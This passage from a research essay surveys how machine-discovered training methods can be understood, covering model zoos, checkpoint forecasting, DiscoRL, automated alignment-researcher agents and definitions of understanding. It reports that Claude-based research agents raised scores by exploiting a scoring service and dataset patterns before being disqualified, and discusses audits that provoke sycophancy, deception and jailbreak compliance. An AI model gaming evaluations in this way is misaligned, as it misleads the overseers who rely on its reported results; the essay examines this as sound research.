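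Researchers also need repeated runs to measure how much the seed matters. *Interfaces and Modules* has only one network for each combination of architecture and recipe. *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) describes zoos of 100 small language models that include repeats. All models in a zoo share the first 85 percent of training, then split into branches that train on different mixtures of text from five sources. Eighty mixtures appear once, and each source is used alone in four branches.

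The spread among those four branches shows how much networks differ when their training text has the same composition. If a method is supposed to recognise the mixture from the weights, the differences between mixtures should be larger than this spread. But the estimate covers only the pure sources, and the seed may matter more or less for a blend.

### Forecasting the end of a run from a checkpoint

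Curve extrapolators such as LC-PFN predict a training run's final score from its scores so far. Städeli and colleagues tested whether the weights in a checkpoint add predictive information beyond those scores. They used nine model zoos of image classifiers and kept all checkpoints from the same run on one side of the train-test split.

In a simulated competition, a predictor repeatedly ranks the runs by forecast final accuracy and stops the lowest. The accuracy lost to bad forecasts is the gap in final accuracy between the best network overall and the best survivor. The table gives averages for three zoos of ResNet-18 networks and vision transformers. LCNet is an older method that extends learning curves, and the predictors in the last four rows use XGBoost. The last column is the share of the truly best networks among the survivors.

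| Information used for ranking | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Best networks kept |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.43 | 11% |
| Accuracy history, with LCNet | 2.47 | 10% |
| Accuracy and loss history | 0.51 | 20% |
| History and averaged SANE codes | 1.85 | 44% |
| Weight statistics | 0.18 | 67% |
| History and weight statistics | 0.17 | 72% |

Most of the improvement over ranking by current accuracy comes from using the training history well. Adding weight statistics cuts the loss by another 0.34 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.51) and keeps many more of the best networks. In six zoos of smaller classifiers, ranking by current accuracy lost only 0.51 points, and using weight statistics alone lost slightly more, at 0.60.

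SANE codes gave the most accurate forecasts of final accuracy in six of the nine zoos, but they were less reliable for choosing which runs to stop. Average error gives every run equal weight, but a single large error about the run that would have finished best can be enough to get that run stopped.

The weight statistics may have done so well because they reveal the configuration. The three zoos where they helped most include networks of very different widths (numbers of channels per layer), and final accuracy varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points in one of them. Wider networks usually start with smaller weights, so the statistics can reveal the width. In one ResNet-18 zoo, selecting networks by these statistics kept 99 percent of the best ones.

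Städeli and colleagues point out this problem and say that a predictor that reads the weights needs to be compared with one given the configuration directly. If the second did as well, the weights would provide only settings that the laboratory had already logged. Another test would compare runs with identical settings and different seeds, where the configuration cannot help predict differences.

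### States that training runs pass through

Checkpoints can also show the path a network took through training. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for common stages in training runs that differed only in their random seed. They trained 40 networks for each task and computed 14 measurements from the weights at every checkpoint. These included two measures of overall size (the L1 and L2 norms), the mean and variance of the weights, and statistics of each weight matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs.

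They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few latent states. Each state stands for a typical combination of the 14 measurements, and the model also estimates how likely each state is to follow another. The fitting procedure searches for states that make the recorded sequences most probable, so nobody has to define the states in advance. A penalty for complexity keeps their number small.

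In the modular addition runs, a small transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks trained on this task show grokking, meaning they first memorise the training examples and only much later get new ones right. Some runs went straight from the first state to the one with low loss on new examples, while others passed through one or two extra states and took thousands of epochs longer.

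Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some successful runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it take longer to converge. A run converges when it reaches a chosen accuracy on new examples. They tested the second condition with a linear regression that predicts a run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints in each state.

| Task | Variance in convergence time explained | Do runs take different paths? |
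|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 98% | Yes |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 51% | No |
| Finding 3 relevant bits out of 40 | 96% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 9% | No |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 91% | Yes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 5% | No |

The regression uses data from the whole run, so the high figures are not forecasts, as Hu and colleagues say. A forecast would predict the convergence time of new runs using only the states from early in each run. Part of the fit may also be arithmetic. Suppose two runs have 1,000 checkpoints each and enter the last state just as they converge. A run that converges at checkpoint 300 spends 70 percent of its time in that state, and one that converges at checkpoint 600 spends 40 percent. The regression could then recover the convergence time by subtraction. The result is still informative, because the states are based only on measurements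 of the weights and yet line up with the moment when a network starts to generalise.

People could describe much of what the model found. In modular addition, the L2 norm was the most important measurement. On the fast path it fell by 1.68 standard deviations after the first state, while on the slower paths it fell by 0.59 or 2.08. So a network generalises soonest if its weights shrink by a moderate amount after it has memorised the examples. But earlier research had linked the norm to grokking, and the states could only reflect what the 14 measurements captured. Using the norm as the only input would show whether the other 13 add anything.

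The pattern in the destabilised CIFAR-100 runs is harder to put into words. On the fast path, the largest change was a drop of 2.12 standard deviations in the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, which is lower when a few large weights dominate. Anyone can compute this ratio, but nothing in the model explains why it should fall when learning is fast.

Hu and colleagues also changed the training method to see whether the detours would disappear. They restored layer normalisation, a standard stabilising component, to the modular addition network and trained it on smaller batches. It converged about 30 times faster, and all the runs followed one path. For CIFAR-100 they did the reverse and removed two stabilising components from ResNet-18. The runs then split between a fast path, which took 3,530 steps on average to converge, and a slow one, which took 7,260.

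In these experiments, detours appear or disappear depending on how stable training is, but each experiment changes several things at once, so they do not show that the detour itself causes the delay. A more direct test of the norm's role is to hold it at a chosen value and leave the rest of training unchanged. Hu and colleagues cite work in which Liu and colleagues did this and largely removed the delay in grokking, and also produced grokking on other data by choosing a bad value for the norm.

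## Training methods found by automated search

Predictors such as NCPL help people choose among known ways of training a network. Software can also search for new training methods by trying many and keeping those that score well. Whether people can read the resulting method depends largely on its form. A search over the parameters of a network can produce a training method that works well but nobody can read. Language-model agents write their methods as program code, which people can read even when they don't know why it works.

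### A learning rule in the form of a network

Reinforcement learning, which Lin and colleagues used on a language model, can also train an agent to collect reward in an environment such as a video game. An update rule, which people usually write as equations, determines how the agent's parameters change after each stretch of experience. One well-known rule, DQN, trains a network to estimate the total future reward that follows each action. Suppose the network estimates 10 for an action, the agent takes it and receives a reward of 1, and the network then estimates 8 for the best next action. If rewards count 1 percent less for each step of delay, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, and DQN moves the original estimate of 10 towards it.

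A Google DeepMind team replaced such equations with a neural network in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) and called the resulting rule DiscoRL. Several of the same researchers had introduced an earlier learned rule, Learned Policy Gradient, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020). It learned both what an agent should predict and how to learn from the predictions. It was trained on simple tasks such as grid worlds, as Gaspard (2026) recounts in *GREMLIN*, but it also worked on Atari games. Another earlier example, VeLO (2022), is a learned optimizer, a network that turns gradients into parameter changes, which AdamW does with a formula.

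The DiscoRL rule takes a short stretch of an agent's experience as input. One reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), lists its contents as the rewards, the signals that mark the end of an episode (one round of a game) and the agent's outputs at each step. These outputs include the policy, which gives the probability of each action, and hundreds of other numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning. The rule works backward through the stretch and produces targets for the policy and the other numbers. The agent then adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

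People decided that a DQN network should estimate future reward, but in DiscoRL the search determines what the network's unnamed outputs represent. The training rule doesn't use the screen image as input, so it can train agents in environments with quite different observations and controls.

### How the rule improves

Oh and colleagues train the rule as follows:

1. Give the rule random parameters, so that at first it changes agents more or less at random.
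2. Put a large population of agents into different environments. Each agent collects experience and updates itself several times with the shared rule.
3. Measure how much reward the updated agents collect.
4. Work backwards through the updates to find how a small change in each of the rule's parameters would have changed that reward. This derivative is the meta-gradient.
5. Adjust the rule in the direction that raises reward, and repeat. Fresh agents replace old ones from time to time, because the rule has to work from the start of training as well as near the end.

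An example shows the calculation in step 4. Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and its reward is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. The rule also has one parameter, η, and adds 2η to θ. With η = 1, the update takes θ to 2 and the reward to −1. There, a small increase in η raises θ by twice as much, and a small increase in θ raises the reward by about twice as much, so the meta-gradient is 2 × 2 = 4. Raising η to 1.1 takes θ to 2.2 and the reward to −0.64. MAGIC uses the same kind of calculation to find the influence of training examples.

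Oh and colleagues found one learning rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, and a second, Disco103, using those games plus two other collections. Disco57 reportedly took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 processors, and Disco103 reportedly took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. People still designed the agents' architecture, the general form of the loss and the procedure for improving the rule.

### Results in environments the rule had not seen

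On Atari, Disco57 scored 13.86, higher than any published rule designed by people. This is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play usually scores 0 and a human tester 1. The agents started from scratch, but the search had used the same games to find the rule, so other environments are a better test. The table gives the results that *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* reports for those environments.

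| Environment | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| ProcGen, games with randomly generated levels | Unseen; better than existing published methods | Used in the search; better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Unseen; third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition | Unseen; better than Disco57 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Unseen; below Disco103 | Unseen; close to the best published result |

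Disco103 matched Disco57 on Atari and beat it everywhere else. That fits the claim by Oh and colleagues that more varied environments lead to a better rule, although the two searches also used different amounts of computation.

Gaspard tested Disco103 on small networks that received a short list of numbers instead of images. They trained for 4 million steps, compared with 200 million in DiscoRL's published Atari tests. He also trained his own rule, GREMLIN, on 16 artificial games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. The table gives the average score of five agents on each game.

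| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six games, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the spread between agents. On Breakout it did hardly better than a rule with random parameters. Gaspard points out that an unsuitable learning rate or too small an agent can make a good rule score poorly, so these scores don't contradict the published ones. But they suggest that the rule's advantage depends on conditions like those in which the search found it. Unlike a formula, DiscoRL has no separate terms to inspect, so finding the cause of the low scores would take more experiments.

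GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all 26 games in Gaspard's tests, including the six in the table, so a search can find a useful rule without any games designed by people. But it scored below DQN on those six, and it comes from a single search that used far less computation than DiscoRL.

### What the unnamed predictions mean

Oh and colleagues found that some of the unnamed numbers carry information about large upcoming rewards and about the future entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the agent will spread its choices. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* adds that they depend on different parts of the screen from the policy and the value estimate. When the researchers disturbed later predictions, the targets for earlier moments changed a great deal. So DiscoRL uses its own forecasts to improve earlier ones, which nobody programmed it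 to do. DQN does the same when it adds the estimate of 8 to the reward of 1.

These findings describe what the numbers correlate with and how the rule uses them, but according to the summary, there is still no clear account of what each number represents. A useful check, as with the double pendulum's variables, would be to repeat the search from another random start and see whether the new predictions contain the same information.

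The analysis covered Disco57, and Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls the inner workings of Disco103 an uninspected black box. Luo examines one part of Disco103, a memory that persists from one update to the next. In Catch, a simple game in which the agent catches a falling ball, Luo multiplied all the rewards by constants between 0.001 and 1,000. With the memory intact, agents scored at least 0.8 over the whole range, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents reached 0.8 only with multipliers of 1 and above.

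The memory therefore helps agents learn from very small rewards. A further experiment suggests that it does so by storing something about the size of the rewards. Luo trained new agents on the smallest rewards, starting them with the memory of agents that had trained on rewards a million times larger. The new agents scored 0.53 when this memory could keep changing, but only 0.02 when Luo reset it to its starting state after each update. Agents that started with memory from training on equally small rewards scored about 0.9 in both cases.

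This finding describes in words what one part of the network does, and Luo reached it without interpreting any of the network's parameters. It may not apply widely, since erasing the memory did not narrow the range of usable rewards on a simplified Breakout, and all 30 of Luo's runs on the full Atari game Pong stayed close to the lowest possible score.

A formula for the whole rule would be more useful than a list of such statements. Luo mentions that researchers analysed an earlier learned rule, which had no persistent memory, and replaced it with a short equation. But *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) reports that formulas scale poorly to rules that have a memory or many inputs, and DiscoRL has both.

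### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Automated researchers search by writing and testing programs. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a team of these agents had done much better than people on an open problem in AI safety. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

The problem is weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher often picked the wrong one, and a student that copied it perfectly would repeat its mistakes.

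Wen and colleagues score a method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

The "score with correct labels" is the same student's score when it trains on the right answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80 percent. A method with a PGR of 0.23 would then bring the student to 64.6 percent, and one with 0.97 would bring it to 79.4 percent.

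Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared findings and code. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents did better when each began from a different, vaguely worded research direction. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, because they could no longer run a small experiment to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

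The comparison with people was unequal because the two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods by their test-set results. They raised some scores by exploiting the scoring service and patterns in the datasets. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified those entries.

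### Overlap Density, step by step

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but they call a few of them alien. Their example is Overlap Density, which had a PGR of 0.75. It tries to pick out the teacher's labels that fit the way the student already represents the examples, and trains only on those:

1. Pass each training example through the student before any fine-tuning, and record the list of numbers in one of its layers. The list places the example at a point in a space with many dimensions.
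2. Test whether the teacher's label can be predicted from that point. To do this, fit a simple classifier to part of the data and apply it to the examples left out.
3. Find the example's nearest neighbours and count how many have the same label.
4. Measure how close the neighbours are, and prefer examples in crowded regions.
5. Prefer examples about which the teacher was moderately sure. The ideal is a probability of about 89 percent for the label it chose.
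6. Put the four scores on a common scale, add them with weights and keep the best half of the examples, balanced between the two labels. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's labels for this half.

If nine of an example's ten nearest neighbours share its label, the label agrees with how the student groups the examples, but if only two do, the teacher may well have mislabelled the example.

A person can read these steps and select the same examples, but it is less clear why the method works. According to the notes in the pseudocode, step 5 is there because a very confident teacher may be relying on a shortcut and a very unsure one is probably guessing. That sounds plausible, but another of the agents' methods starts with the half of the examples about which the teacher was *most* confident, and it reached 0.68. There were good reasons for either choice. Dropping one of the four scores at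 a time would show which of them the result depends on.

Steps 1 to 4 use the positions of examples inside the student network, and nobody can say what most of those dimensions stand for. The steps fit on a page, but they work only because a network has already arranged the examples in a useful way.

The highest-scoring method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, with a PGR of 0.93, is longer but no more unusual. It finds a direction inside the student that separates true from false statements, and gives more weight to the teacher's labels that agree with that direction. After a first round of training, it makes random changes to some of the student's parameters and favours the changes that make the student's answers confident and consistent when the two replies swap places. It repeats the whole process 16 times and combines the results.

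### How well the methods carried over

Wen and colleagues tested whether the methods worked beyond chat by applying two of them to checking mathematics and computer code. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code result was still about double that of the best method tuned by people. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers that the student gives before any training, and those were much poorer for code.

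Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The method, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original task, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and uses the student's own predictions to correct it. It raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers found that the model's predictions on the production data were too weak to correct the labels, and they suspect that their way of eliciting them was too simple. Because they tested only one method and one way of eliciting predictions, the result is little evidence about the agents' other ideas. It does show that knowing how a method works can help people diagnose a failure, since they could trace this one to a particular step. Gaspard could not do that for Disco103 on Breakout.

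### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In a larger study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, bias and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

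Chen and colleagues scored the agents' methods on three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, they measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. With only two benchmarks, for example, a method that closes 20 percent of the gap on one and 45 percent on the other scores √(0.20 × 0.45), or 30 percent. A method that makes no progress on even one benchmark scores zero, however well it does on the others.

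For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues held out a benchmark that the agents never saw. The agents' top method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better in almost all comparisons under Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behavior. Petri is a stronger check than the held-out benchmarks because it played no part in choosing the methods, though a language model also does the grading.

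The improvements may have come with some loss of general ability, which the study could not measure well. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests were small enough to miss a drop of about 10 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them.

For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, after working for up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result and could not improve their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and choosing the best of many favours lucky ones.

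The agents did about as well in 30 runs that began from one of the researchers' ideas as in 30 runs in which they chose their own direction. Both groups of agents could read the same published research, so this comparison is weak evidence about the value of human ideas in general.

In a test closer to a laboratory's real work, Chen and colleagues also had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agents were trying to raise the model's score on the Petri audit, so the audit no longer served as an independent test. Their best result scored 65 percent, which looks much better than the attempt on Sonnet 4. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent.

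### Whether the methods are becoming harder to read

A search that rewards only the score could keep adding tricks until nobody can understand the result. The two studies had different results on whether this happens. Wen and colleagues tracked the length of the code, the length of its pseudocode and a complexity rating from a language model. All three rose at first and then levelled off, while the PGR kept rising. In the August study, a language model rated the complexity of the agents' written descriptions, and the ratings rose throughout the run for all ten failures.

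The added complexity may not have improved the methods much. Later methods were both more complex and better, but Chen and colleagues found that among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. The agents may have been adding to earlier methods without removing parts that no longer helped. If so, people could shorten many of these methods by ablation with little loss in score.

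Most of the August methods were also conventional. On sycophancy, 98 percent of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from earlier research. On deception, the best agent and the best human researcher arrived at the same central idea of training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. Chen and colleagues got more unusual methods by having a language model reject familiar ones. In the Petri audit, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

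### The "alien science" warning

Wen and colleagues use the phrase "alien science" when discussing where such research might lead. They write that people can still understand the agents' ideas and can check one in far less time than it would take to invent it. But they expect ideas that are hard to verify to appear eventually if researchers reward only outcomes. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing", which means making repeated small changes that raise a score. Anthropic is more cautious in its announcement, saying only that this could happen, and adds that ideas could be corrupt in ways that people find hard to catch.

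In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) use "alien" in a much milder way, for research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas and searched for combinations that fit together but lie outside the experience of any group of authors. Anyone in the field can read the proposals, and some may look obvious afterwards. Overlap Density is alien in this way, since it surprised Wen and colleagues but they could explain every step.

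So neither Anthropic study contains an example of what the warning describes. DiscoRL comes closer, because its search rewarded only the agents' success and did not require a rule that people can follow. Automated researchers are more constrained, because they have to write their methods as code and tend to borrow from published research. But writing a method as code doesn't guarantee that people can understand it, since a few clear lines can train a network and then leave all the important decisions to it.

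The agents in both Anthropic studies also kept the same parameters, so the score determined which methods survived but did not change how the agents wrote or reasoned. Training an agent on the results of its research, as Lin and colleagues did using forecasts in place of most experiments, would put more pressure on it to find whatever works. The warning seems most relevant to that kind of training.

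Wen and colleagues suggest legibility training as a remedy, which would train the agents to produce work that people can follow and check. They give it one sentence, don't say how to do it, and did not test it. Chen and colleagues didn't test it either, but they imposed a rule with a similar purpose. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. A language model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two didn't match or if the paper left out anything needed to repeat the work. The agent could not edit the paper after seeing the result, so it could not invent a better reason later.

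This rule makes the descriptions complete, but it doesn't make them clear. "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", the best agent's paper on deception, is so hard to read that its main addition to the shared idea is difficult to find, though simple. The method trains the model on pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model learns to correct false statements without contradicting everything it reads. Even a clear paper would only give the agent's original reason for expecting the method to work, and the method might succeed for a different reason.

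A test of legibility training could compare agents rewarded only for their scores with agents also rewarded for clear explanations. Readers would use each explanation to predict what happens when part of the method is removed or the method is applied to new data, and experiments would then check those predictions. This would be safer than asking readers to rate clarity, because an agent could learn to earn high ratings by writing persuasively. The comparison would also show how much, if at all, rewarding clear explanations lowers the agents' scores.

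## What would count as understanding

Rewarding agents for clear explanations only makes sense if people agree on what an explanation should achieve. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several standards. People might understand something if they can predict and control it, give a much shorter description of it, derive its behavior from its workings, or reason about it in their heads.

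Suppose a laboratory has NCPL, the network that predicts a training run's final loss from its configuration. The laboratory knows the network's test scores but not how the network works. It would meet some of these standards but not others, so it is unclear whether it understands how a run's settings determine its loss.

### Prediction and control

On the simplest view, understanding a result means being able to predict and control it. By that standard, the laboratory understands training loss fairly well for models close in size to those in its logs. It can rank the larger Marin runs almost correctly, and it can choose learning rates and batch sizes about as well as the StepLaw formulas can. It understands loss less well for models with more than a billion parameters, for which NCPL tends to recommend learning rates that are too high.

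Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform technology, but they think scientists would still want to understand how the predictions come about. Similarly, they argue that chemists who found a new material that greatly improves batteries would not have gained understanding unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without a computer.

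A lookup table is an even harder case for this view. Suppose a training run has 12 settings with ten possible values each, which makes a trillion configurations. Someone trains a model with every configuration and records the losses. Anyone with the table could forecast any of these runs and find the best one. But it would be odd to say that they understand training, because the table doesn't show why one configuration beats another and has no entry for an eleventh value of any setting.

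I think this objection shows that prediction and control are not a full definition of understanding, but it applies less to NCPL. The table needs a trillion runs to cover a trillion cases. Zhang and colleagues fitted NCPL to 3,225 runs, and it predicts others, including runs of larger models. A predictor can do that only by using some pattern that the old and new runs share, even if the person using it doesn't know what the pattern is.

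The owner still has only outside reasons to believe a forecast, such as NCPL's track record. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares predictions without explanations to prophecies, which people can believe only for reasons of this kind. NCPL's record is a decent reason to trust its forecast for another ordinary Marin run. If it forecasts an unusually low loss for a strange configuration, the record is little evidence that the forecast is right, and the owner has to run the experiment.

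### Compression

The table of a trillion losses is as long as the results it describes, whereas the Chinchilla law replaces hundreds of results with five numbers. One could therefore measure understanding by how much an explanation shortens the description of the facts. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a score of this kind. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The score is:

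total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits, and a lower total is better. The first term counts the free choices in the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing one coin flip is worth one bit.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate does so if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has two halves that use the same eight inputs. In each half, seven AND or OR gates narrow the eight inputs down to one output, with NOT gates at some of the connections, and a final OR gate combines the two halves. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2^8 = 256 combinations of inputs. ARC explains this in stages:

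1. Without an explanation, each output might as well be a coin flip. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR. Stating this costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. At the eight inputs, one half has a NOT exactly where the other lacks one, and at the seven later connections the halves match. Stating this costs 15 more bits. It implies that corresponding signals in the two halves tend to differ, with a correlation of −1 at the inputs. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation halves at each of the three layers of gates and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17.
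4. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Stating this costs 7 more bits. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the two halves always give opposite outputs and one of them is always TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The third stage improves the score by less than a tenth of a bit, but the fourth depends on it. An automated search that kept only patterns with a large immediate benefit could easily have missed the full explanation.

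A lookup table that lists all 256 outputs takes 256 bits to state and leaves no surprise, so its total score is the same as with no explanation. But ARC accepts a table for facts that a network has memorised, provided no other explanation has a lower total. That seems right for something like a list of phone numbers, which has little pattern to find.

### Charging for predictions instead of weights

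NCPL does very badly if its explanation has to include every weight, because its 1.7 billion parameters take up about 27 billion bits at 16 bits each, while the losses it predicts would fit in a small spreadsheet. But a fitting procedure produced those parameters from earlier results, and anyone with the same results and software could produce them again.

The sequential code length takes this into account. Imagine that two people have the same list of configurations and the same fitting program, including its random seed. One of them also has the results and sends them to the other one at a time. Before each result, both fit the predictor to all the earlier results, so they get the same probabilities for the next one. A result with a high probability takes few bits to send:

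code length = sum over all i of −log2 p(result i, given results 1 to i − 1)

The sender never has to transmit the weights. Memorising doesn't help, because the predictor has to assign a probability to each result before seeing it.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a root-mean-square size of s, recording each result takes on average log2(s) bits plus a constant. The constant depends on how finely people round the results and cancels out in a comparison. Reducing the error from s1 to s2 saves log2(s1/s2) bits per result, so halving the error saves one bit.

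The table applies this to the published errors on larger models. Its results are calculated from those errors and were not reported by Zhang and colleagues or Li and Liu. The calculation uses mean absolute errors, which are proportional to root-mean-square errors when the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| Bits per run that NCPL saves over | Marin | StepLaw |
|---|---|---|
| One Chinchilla law | 0.51 | 0.98 |
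| The law refitted to the training records | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The test sets contain 415 larger Marin runs and 694 larger StepLaw runs, so NCPL saves about 890 bits compared with the single law and about 260 compared with the refitted one. Using the higher Marin error that Li and Liu measured for the released network lowers the 0.29 to 0.12.

Even these savings may be overstated. A full sequential code also counts the bits needed for early predictions, when the predictor has seen only a few runs. A formula with five numbers probably becomes useful after fewer runs than a large network does, so NCPL could lose its 260-bit saving before it reaches the larger models. Both people must also start with a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, so the score does not count what the language model learned from text.

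A short code is good evidence that a predictor has found a regularity, but weaker evidence that anyone understands it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't obviously make the contents clearer. They still connect understanding with compression, but only with the kind that helps people understand. That restriction is reasonable, but it means compression alone cannot define understanding.

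### Mechanism without readability

ARC has since changed its standard. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton says the group made some progress with bits of surprise but found it hard to say why an explanation had to meet that requirement. He prefers to judge an explanation by what it lets an algorithm calculate.

Someone can estimate how often a network gives a certain output by running it on many random inputs and counting. This is inductive reasoning, since it assumes that whatever caused the output in the sample also causes it on other inputs, without identifying the cause. A deductive estimate would instead use the network's weights and a description of the inputs. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic.

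ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic method can estimate it at least as well. The method may need advice that points out hidden structure in the network, such as a backdoor. Hilton calls this advice an explanation. It is a string of bits for an algorithm to use, and he says a human need not understand it.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the working rule for mechanistic estimates, which is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, an estimate must not rely on them doing so on other inputs.

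His example is the share of whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52 percent. The mechanistic method starts at 50 percent, because there is no known reason for even or odd counts to be more common, and treats the numbers as unrelated to one another. The check then changes the estimate only for those 1,000 numbers, so the estimate for the whole range is 50.000002 percent. This could be badly wrong, but ARC thinks there would then be a reason for the imbalance, which someone could supply as advice.

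NCPL breaks this rule because its weights come from past runs and its forecasts depend on new runs following the same relation between settings and loss. The argument for trusting NCPL also breaks the rule, because it uses the errors on held-out runs to predict the errors on runs that nobody has done.

The Chinchilla law also breaks the rule, although anyone can read it. Hoffmann and colleagues got its numbers, including the exponent 0.34, by fitting measured losses, not by deriving them from how networks learn. A finding can therefore be readable without describing a mechanism, or the reverse.

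A mechanistic account of training loss would use a description of the text, the network's design and the rule that updates its parameters to calculate how the parameters, and therefore the loss, change at each step. The calculation might have millions of terms, too many for a person to follow. But it could in principle forecast a kind of failure that does not appear in any log, which NCPL has little chance of doing.

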